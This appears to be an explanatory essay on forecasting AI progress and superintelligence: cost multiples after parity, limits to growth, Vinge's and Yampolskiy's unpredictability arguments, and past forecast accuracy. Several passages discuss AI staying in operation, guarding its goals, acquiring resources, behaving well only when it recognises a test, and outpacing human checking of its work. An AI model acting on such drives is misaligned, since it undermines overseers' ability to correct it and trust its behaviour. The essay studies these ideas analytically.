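(2050 − year of parity) × log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

With parity in 2042 and fourfold growth, for example, this is 8 × 0.602, or 4.8 orders of magnitude.

| Year of parity | Source of the date | Gain at 1.5 times a year | Gain at 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Metaculus | 3.2 (1,500 times) | 10.8 (70 billion times) |
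| 2042 | AI Impacts | 1.4 (26 times) | 4.8 (66,000 times) |
| 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 0.5 (3 times) | 1.8 (64 times) |

The experts' median year of 2050 would leave no time for any gain.

These multiples describe how much cheaper or more plentiful human-level work would become. If AI reaches parity in 2042 and the multiple grows fourfold each year, the money that paid for one AI worker in 2042 would pay for about 66,000 equally capable ones in 2050. Together, they might well amount to a superintelligence, but the table doesn't show how much more intelligent any one of them would become.

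At the fourfold rate, a tenfold gain takes 20 months and a millionfold gain takes ten years. A millionfold gain by 2050 would therefore require parity by about 2040, which has roughly a one in five chance based on the Forecasting Research Institute experts' figures. At 1.5 times a year, a millionfold gain takes 34 years, so it could not happen by 2050 under any of these forecasts.

Some of the gain might only bring the cost of AI down to the cost of people. The institute's definition allows AI to cost five times as much as human labour. If the first system to meet the definition cost that much, its cost would match a person's after 14 months at the fourfold rate, or after four years at the slower rate of 1.5 times a year. If that system arrived in 2047, AI would still cost more than people in 2050 at the slower rate.

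The figure of 70 billion is the least reliable in the table, because it depends on 18 years of uninterrupted progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, they would be nearly 400 million times as efficient after 18 years. The low end of Davidson and Houlden's guess for how much training efficiency could still improve is only a millionfold, and some of that improvement would happen before 2032.

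### Can the growth last?

Investment will probably slow first. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion. That is well short of 2.5-fold growth, and not all the money goes to AI. If the four companies' spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the world's current annual economic output within six years. Sales of AI chips have grown a little faster than the four companies' spending. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue, most of it from data centres, rose 106 per cent in the year to July 2026.

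Genewein and colleagues reply that income from AI could pay for further investment, and that progress would need less money if it came mainly from better algorithms. The table already assumes no growth in investment, but a slowdown in spending could also reduce the gains it includes, because chip makers would have less money for new designs and AI researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

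Electricity could limit growth by the early 2030s. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they met limits on power and other inputs. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, that would take about six years. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A site a hundred times larger would use about a fifth as much electricity as the United States does on average.

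According to the website Aigazine, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1 per cent to 7 per cent by 2030 and 12 per cent by 2040. If so, the share would grow sevenfold by 2030 but only by about 70 per cent over the next decade, so most of the growth in computing after 2030 would have to come from chips that do more with each unit of energy. Genewein and colleagues also warn that large models could spend more and more of their time moving data between chips, so each extra chip may add less useful computing.

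The AI Futures Project allows for a slowdown of this kind. According to a reply to a reader on its blog, computation and the number of human researchers grow more slowly in its model the further ahead it projects.

Training data are also running short. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. AI can write more, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse. A better method is to have a model use extra computation to search for good answers, then train the next model on those answers. AlphaZero used a similar method to improve at chess and Go. AI systems can also collect data by acting in simulations or working with users.

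Genewein and colleagues think that with these methods the shortage might delay progress rather than stop it, because developers could produce more data as computing power grew. But computing power used to produce data is not available for other work, so useful output would grow less than effective compute.

Algorithms have improved threefold a year partly because AI companies have kept hiring. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Another ten years at that rate would multiply the staff by more than 6,000. That is impossible with people alone, so AI would have to do most of the additional research.

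Genewein and colleagues think AI could rapidly expand the research workforce. The chip industry took decades to increase its research staff 18-fold, but a company with human-level AI researchers could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computers from other work. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, after little more than a year the company could run the larger number permanently without taking those computers. More researchers would provide only more thinking, and they would still need time and computers for their experiments.

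Sustaining the fourfold rate therefore doesn't require progress to accelerate, but it probably does require AI to do enough AI research to replace the growth in human staff. Otherwise, algorithmic progress would slow and the gain by 2050 would be closer to the figure in the 1.5-fold column.

Governments or companies could also slow AI deliberately, for instance after a serious accident. Genewein and colleagues consider this plausible but hard to coordinate, because anyone who slows down alone may fall behind their rivals. A pause would have a limited effect on the largest figures in the table. Each year without progress would take 0.6 orders of magnitude off the fourfold column, so if AI reaches parity in 2032, a five-year pause would still leave a gain of nearly eight orders of magnitude by 2050.

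### Growth in research effort after parity

The table assumes a fixed amount of hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse let hardware grow and estimated what they call AI research effort, which is the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to contribute as much as all the AI systems doing research. They thought this effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in 2025, because the computation available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of work each unit of computation could support was growing about tenfold. Human research effort was growing about 4 per cent a year.

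They then considered two cases for the ten years after AI research effort matches the human total.

| Average yearly growth after parity | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | none | 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computation for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| Increase in research effort over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

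Only the slower case describes growth without an explosion, because the faster one includes a software feedback loop. In the slower case, parity arrives after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. If this case began in 2042, AI research effort would grow about 390,000-fold by 2050. That is six times the corresponding figure for cost, mainly because the number of computers keeps growing.

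The slower case still makes some optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the computation for running AI doubles every year, growing about a thousandfold in a decade, even though the power shortage has stopped training runs from growing. If chips became 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year, this growth would still take about 18 times as much electricity. It might be possible because a company can run copies of an AI system at many separate sites, whereas a single training run is harder to divide.

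MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of technological progress in ten years. They later raised the requirement to about 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and equipment shortages. Growth in their slower case exceeds even this by a factor of a thousand. (A later passage in the paper gives a ten-billion-fold increase without further growth in computing power, but their table supports only ten-million-fold.) The comparison assumes that enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. They argued that AI researchers could design much better experiments and replace some with simulations, and that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not.

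### Kurzweil's billionfold gain

The best-known forecast of a very large gain by mid-century comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that the AI created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel.

The billion is a ratio of computing power. Kurzweil assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion people perform 10²⁶. He expected a computer costing $1,000 to match that total by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on such computers, it would buy a billion of them.

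Spending has grown sooner than he expected. The $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 is already close to his $1 trillion figure, although it also pays for buildings and other equipment.

Hardware is behind Ray Kurzweil's schedule. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020. A graphics card that sold for $1,000 in 2025 performs about 6 × 10¹³ standard operations a second, or about 10¹⁵ at very low precision, which is 10 to 200 times fewer than he expected. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to grow about fourfold a year, compared with its long-term rate of 1.5-fold a year.

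Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI task to fall at about the same rate, fourfold a year, once better algorithms are included. Kurzweil's billionfold gain by 2045 is therefore possible if algorithmic efficiency counts as computing power and the hardware and algorithm trends both continue for another 19 years. With the hardware trend alone, the world's yearly spending would buy only a few times to a few dozen times the computing power he attributed to all human brains.

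## Can people predict a mind more capable than their own?

People can predict some things about a mind more capable than their own, such as whether it will win a game, but not everything it will do. The formal arguments rule out perfect prediction but still allow a lot of useful prediction. How much people could predict in practice depends mainly on whether they know the system's goals and can learn the ideas it uses.

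### Vinge's argument

Vinge first met the problem as a writer of fiction. When he tried a story about an amplified mind, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge applied the same thought to the real future. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology will produce minds more intelligent than people.
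2. Those minds will then do the inventing and planning that drive events, and do it much faster.
3. Human models of the future assume that human minds do the inventing and planning.
4. Those models will therefore stop working.

Vinge supported step 2 by comparing people with other animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected an equally large change from machines that run such tests much faster than people can.

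Step 3 is mostly implicit in the essay and is true of only some models. A forecast of next year's software industry relies on many assumptions about human programmers, but the law of conservation of energy doesn't depend on who does the inventing.

Vinge called the arrival of such minds the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers already saw an "opaque wall across the future". When asked about the term in 1998, he said he meant a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. He did not mean that growth, or anything else, becomes infinite.

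His own essay still predicts that superhuman minds will communicate far faster than speech allows, and that parts of them may merge or copy themselves. In a message headed *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) also pointed out that if the Singularity is defined as the point beyond which prediction is meaningless, its existence depends on the observer. It would disappear for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if technology kept accelerating as before.

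### Three ideas with one name

Writers often use "singularity" for other ideas. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought and described a modest and a strong claim for each.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
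| Event horizon | Minds beyond the human level will make the future different in kind | The future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can create still more intelligent ones | The feedback quickly produces superintelligence, before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The modest claims support one another, but Yudkowsky noted that the strong ones tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, for example, assumes that computing will keep improving at its old rate after AI overtakes people. An intelligence explosion would change that rate, and if the future were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could extend the trend at all.

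A forecast that AI will be a million times ahead of humans by 2050 contradicts the claim that nothing about the period is predictable. But some things could still be unpredictable. For example, the cost of a fixed task might fall along a predictable curve even if nobody could foresee what billions of AI systems would do with the savings.

Vinge's considered view was closer to the narrower claim. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. They most often criticised the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the mailing list where the debate continued, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if technical progress continued, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances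 of the past". He admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he found Hanson's more moderate view increasingly plausible.

### The chess example

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of a mind that people can't fully predict. If you could predict its every move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves. But they knew it would play to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone.

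Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the programmers lose the ability to predict exact moves "without machine aid". Someone with a copy of the program and the same hardware could predict Deep Blue's moves by running the copy, without understanding any of them. This is less helpful for a system that acts in the wider world, because the copy would need the same observations as the original and about as much computing power.

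*Vingean uncertainty* means being less sure of an agent's next action but more sure of the final result. It grows with the gap in ability. A player can't say who will win against an equal opponent, but can expect to lose 99.9 per cent of decisive games against an opponent rated 1,200 Elo points higher. Even so, many of the moves that cause the loss will surprise the weaker player.

An observer who can't predict Deep Blue's exact moves can still expect it to win, because the observer knows that it chooses moves to win. Suppose the observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to play badly. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the observer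 missed, while one by the random program is probably a blunder.

Someone who can't predict every move may still predict most of them. Some replies in chess are so obvious that a beginner can see them coming. A player who predicted each move correctly 90 per cent of the time would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of predicting every move in a 40-move game, if the errors were independent. Many people know perfect play in noughts and crosses, so no program can surprise them with a better strategy.

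### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the chess argument into a general proof. He defined unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even if its final goals are known. He then argued by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

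The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The person predicts the decisions by thinking, not by running a copy of the system.
- The predictions arrive early enough to use. Given a thousand years, a person might work out what a very fast but otherwise ordinary mind would decide in a day.
- The predictions cover every situation in which the system shows its superiority. Someone who can predict a few of its decisions does not thereby match its intelligence.

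Under these assumptions, the argument shows that nobody can predict *all* the decisions. People might still be able to predict a particular decision, most of the decisions, or their combined result. Yampolskiy accepted much of this. He wrote that statistical prediction could still do better than chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between.

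He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. The rule fits individual chess moves but not the results of games, because a wider gap in skill makes the winner easier to predict.

Safety requires people to rule out harmful actions, not to predict every action. Yampolskiy's proof therefore does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. If a computer has no connection of any kind to a missile, you can be confident that its programs won't launch the missile, even if you can't predict what else they will do. But a very capable system might find a connection its designers had overlooked.

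An agent can be hard to predict without being more intelligent than whoever is predicting it. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites work by the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who showed that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another by watching each other's actions. Yampolskiy noted that an AI system less capable than people overall could surprise them by searching through options that people find hard to explore. A superintelligence would therefore surprise people partly because it is another agent, and a different kind of agent from them.

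### What Rice's theorem implies

Another argument relies on the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result about whether programs stop. It applies to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it.

For example, suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "attack". To learn whether some program P ever stops, you could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word only if P stops, so you could use the checker to find out whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so no such checker can exist.

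The theorem rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but people can still know how some programs behave. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "attack". Engineers have proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of nearly 10,000 lines of code, meets its specification. They could do this because they designed the kernel to make such a proof possible, instead of starting with an arbitrary program that somebody else had written.

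Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. But developers could build systems entirely from operations they had already proved to be aligned, and require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. It is unclear whether a system built this way could be as capable as the best neural networks.

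In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that guarantees of an AI's safety would not last. He agrees that it is possible in principle to check how a fixed, finite system will behave, although this could take impossibly long. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once a system can rewrite itself, he argues, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will still be safe after the next change. He infers that a guarantee can last only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour.

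That inference is too strong if it is meant to cover every individual system. A system could accept a change to itself only after checking a proof that the change preserves some safety property. It would then keep the property through any number of changes, though it would also reject safe changes that it could not prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts methods of this kind as sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. This is a serious practical drawback that competing developers might not accept, but it does not make such methods impossible.

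Some researchers doubt that Rice's theorem applies to the traits people care about. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) found that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. Deciding this is therefore not necessarily impossible, contrary to a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues on containing superintelligence.

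Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't depend on a difference in intelligence. It covers unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones, and it would limit a superintelligence that tried to predict its own successors. So undecidability is no reason to expect an AI system a million times ahead of people to be harder to predict than one ten times ahead.

### What people could still predict

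People can often predict the broad outcome of a process without knowing its details. Yampolskiy cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld's study of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run every step, yet a simpler set of rules correctly predicts the large-scale behaviour. Similarly, people can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

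Some of the safest predictions about a superintelligence come from physical law. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that people could at least rule out some possibilities, such as those that violate the laws of physics. These exclusions are only as reliable as the physics behind them. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could have shone for only tens of millions of years, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion.

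Economics may also allow some predictions. Bostrom expected economic rationality to make parts of AI systems' behaviour predictable if several independent systems compete. For instance, they would probably not waste scarce energy for long, because more efficient rivals would outcompete any that did. The prediction is much weaker for a single system without rivals.

Knowing the system's goals would help people most in predicting the outcome. Bostrom reasoned that an extremely capable system would be able to make the world fit its values, so people who knew those values could predict roughly where the world would end up. He thought a small number of plausible values might each define a possible long-term future. But he conceded that people could predict this correctly and still be unable to work out the details. For example, they might know that a system's goal was to maximise pleasure but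 not know which arrangement of matter would do so.

Chess makes predicting from goals look easier than it would be elsewhere. The rules allow only harmless ways to win, so spectators need not worry about the method. Yampolskiy noted that most of the infinitely many paths to any desirable result are undesirable. If a company told a superintelligence to raise profits, its managers could confidently predict higher profits without knowing whether the money would come from better products or from fraud.

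Some predictions don't require people to know the final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that systems with very different goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same subgoals. Bostrom later developed the idea as "instrumental convergence". The usual list is:

- staying in operation, since a system that no longer exists can do little for its goal
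- keeping the goal unchanged
- becoming more capable
- acquiring resources such as energy, money and computing power.

Yampolskiy quotes an example in which observers find superconducting cables inside a giant alien machine. They could infer that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for.

Convergent subgoals can help people predict general tendencies, such as that a system might seek more computing power, but not how or when it would do so, or how much it would seek. Even these predictions depend on the system pursuing its goals consistently and on the subgoal's benefits outweighing its drawbacks. A system whose only goal is to finish a calculation and then switch itself off has little use for extra resources and no reason to keep running afterwards.

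### When the goals are unknown

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the software. Developers of modern AI systems mostly shape behaviour through training, then have to infer the system's goals, if it has stable ones, from that behaviour. Yampolskiy noted that in most real cases people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better".

More observation may not make a more capable mind predictable. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that observers cannot work out from behaviour alone both what an agent wants and how rationally it pursues its goals. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. To tell which, you need other information, such as how the player reasons. A capable AI might also recognise a test and behave as the testers wish, whatever its goals are.

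Uncertainty about a system's goals matters more as its capability increases. When people are wrong about a weak system's goal, its limited abilities still restrict what can happen. If a system can achieve almost anything it aims for, the same mistake can make the whole forecast wrong. Greater capability therefore improves predictions only when people have identified the goal correctly.

### Ten times and a million times

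A mind that runs a million times faster than a human's isn't necessarily different in kind from one that runs ten times faster. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is also better in quality, much as Bostrom later separated speed from quality. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of life, would reach any human insight.

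If an AI surpasses people only in speed or number of copies, a person could still understand each step of its work but might not have time to read every step. For example, if checking a piece of work takes a person a tenth as long as producing it would, one person can check only as much work as ten people could produce in the same time.

| AI output, in workers' worth | People needed to check everything | Share that one person can check |
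|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001% |

If an AI system produces ten times as much work as a human, one diligent person can follow all of it. At a million times, checking the work would take a workforce the size of a large company's, and the checkers would also have to share their findings with one another. Sampling would help with routine work, but it could easily miss one unusual decision that changed everything after it. Predicting the work is harder than checking it, because the forecaster has to reach the conclusions before the system does.

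A more capable mind could also be hard to predict because it uses concepts that people lack. Yampolskiy quotes a description of "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an agent uses facts unknown to people to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. A tenth-century scholar with complete drawings of a radio could have checked that every wire was in place but, without the idea of electromagnetic waves, would have had no reason to expect it to carry a voice across the sea.

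A child born in the tenth century could presumably have learned modern physics at a modern school, so people can lack a concept and still be capable of understanding it. Hanson made a similar argument in reply to Vinge, who had compared people facing superhuman minds with goldfish facing people. Hanson argued that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, but that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this.

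Hal Finney, another contributor to the debate, thought even the comparison with lower animals was less discouraging than it seemed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He noted that butterflies successfully treat people as a possible threat, while lice and cockroaches thrive alongside them. Insects predict the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them without understanding any of it. This is only partly reassuring, because natural selection shaped those instincts through many deaths over many generations, and they did not prepare cockroaches for insecticide.

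Vinge came to think that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a person's. The mind might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, because it would draw on a vast amount of processing outside its awareness. People might then be able to follow its stated reasons without being able to tell why its intuitions were right.

No one has found a specific multiple of human ability beyond which people can't understand a mind. Measures of computing power or cost could not identify one, because they don't show how much of a system's advantage comes from new concepts. A system that produces ten times as much as a human but uses one idea nobody can grasp could be harder to predict than a system that does a million times as much ordinary work.

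## Why would rapid AI progress make events hard to forecast?

Rapid AI progress makes events hard to forecast because small errors in estimating its pace grow quickly, and because new technologies could arrive faster than people can study their effects. Forecasting would be hard even if people could predict what each AI system would do.

Forecasts can fail people in three ways. People may not know when a large gain in AI will come, they may not know what it will lead to, or they may get the information too late to respond. These failures need different remedies. A better model of AI progress might predict the timing of gains more accurately, but it would not help a government that learns of a new system only after a company has used it for months.

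### How small errors grow

A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the one before it took. This multiple is below 1 if returns to software research are above 1.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gain after 2 years | Gain after 4 years | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
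| 0.8 times | 5.0 times | 150 times | 5 years |
| 0.9 times | 4.4 times | 29 times | 9 years |
| 1.0 times | 4.0 times | 16 times | 20 years |
| 1.1 times | 3.8 times | 11 times | 57 years |

After two years, the fastest case is only about 30 per cent ahead of the slowest, yet it reaches a millionfold gain 52 years sooner. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell these cases apart so early. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered its time horizons for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is more than the gap after two years between the cases with multiples of 0.9 and 1.1.

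After four years the cases look very different, but in the fastest one the gain takes only 11 more months to rise from 150-fold to a millionfold.

The median of the four results is about 14 years, which would be wrong by more than five years in every case. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and the average or median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

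GovAI's paper of September 2026 has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They averaged estimates from three areas of AI research and calculated that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

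The calculation leaves out shortages of computation and data, and its inputs are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for r includes values below 1, and one interval starts at 0.38. The average also relies on a λ of 1.40, which would mean doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take nearly two years.

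The size of the automated workforce is just as uncertain. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

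### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events related to risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters were further off. AI scored much higher than they had anticipated on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

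Later forecasts had the same weakness. In late 2025 the institute asked its expert panel about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

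Because there were only 15 problems, a few more solutions looked like five years' progress in weeks. At the time of the survey, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the advance was smaller than it appears from the percentages.

In April 2026 the panel predicted METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, which was then an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. The forecasts will be right only if progress almost stops for the rest of the year.

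According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought that by the end of 2026 AI might be able to complete tasks that take people around 100 hours, succeeding half the time. METR may not be able to check this with its current tasks.

It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast has come true. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics (Murphy and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-built proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the seven problems. If mathematicians accept the proof and decide that it meets the prize's terms, the event will have happened 14 years before the deadline.

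Bold predictions about AI have often set dates that were too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ them. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists do other work too, and hospitals change slowly.

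The AI Futures Project estimates that its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, has come closer than either, with progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events the scenario predicts for late 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the project was assessing its own forecast, and the comparison cannot test the most dramatic part of the scenario, which has not yet had time to happen.

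Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (a 2026 post) shows that forecasters generally moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier during 2023 and 2024, and later during 2025. Everyone in the post who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Someone who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. These shared swings suggest that forecasters react strongly to the latest few AI models, though the post covers only a small group of people who follow the same news.

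Forecasts for the economy have had less time to prove right or wrong. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert made these predictions:

- At the 15 largest technology companies, people with up to a year's experience would still make up only about 7 per cent of new hires in 2040, compared with 15 per cent in 2023.
- The value of top AI companies per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030.
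- The capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030.
- There was an even chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion.

Most of these forecasts describe gradual change, with data centres growing by only about 17 per cent a year. But panel members who gave similar numbers disagreed about the causes. Some thought a financial bubble explained the high company values and the new data centres. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without extra staff. Two people with these different views could agree on a figure for 2030 and still expect very different things afterwards.

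The panel was more openly uncertain about AI's overall effect. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24 per cent chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. The remaining 30 per cent was for smaller effects.

### A century in a decade

Even if people knew when AI could do most research, they would not know what would happen next. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast.

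"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a scenario in which the century of progress after 1925 takes only ten years. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to choose a quite different and much riskier course.

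MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. They suggest picturing the past century at its normal speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same history would just take less time.

Rapid AI progress would fit far more technological change into each election cycle, court case and legislative process. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years' worth of progress at today's rate. Oracle sued Google over software copyright in 2010, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 2021. A similar case would span more than a century's worth of progress. The European Union took over three years to pass its AI Act after it was proposed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models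 when ChatGPT appeared during that time. At the faster pace, they would have had to keep up with more than 30 years' worth of new inventions.

Treaties can take even longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. Just describing possible futures takes time too. The UK Government Office for Science developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, according to its report *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

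Technological progress at ten times the current pace would make forecasting harder, as well as decision-making, because a one-year forecast would have to cover as much new technology as a ten-year forecast does now. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts became little better than chance about five years ahead. If new technology were the main source of surprise, the faster pace might make forecasts that poor within six months. Forecasts would probably stay useful for longer on subjects that technology affects less, such as the date of an election.

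The order in which technologies arrive also matters more when there is little time between them. GovAI's paper gives the example of AI that could help someone make a biological weapon arriving before adequate safeguards against misuse. Five important technologies can arrive in 120 orders. Forecasters could correctly predict that all five would arrive and still be wrong about the result, because people would have little time to adjust to one before the next came.

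### Experiments, construction and adoption

The argument from compression assumes that the world changes about as fast as AI research allows. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work and industries such as medicine are cautious about anything that could cause harm. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors.

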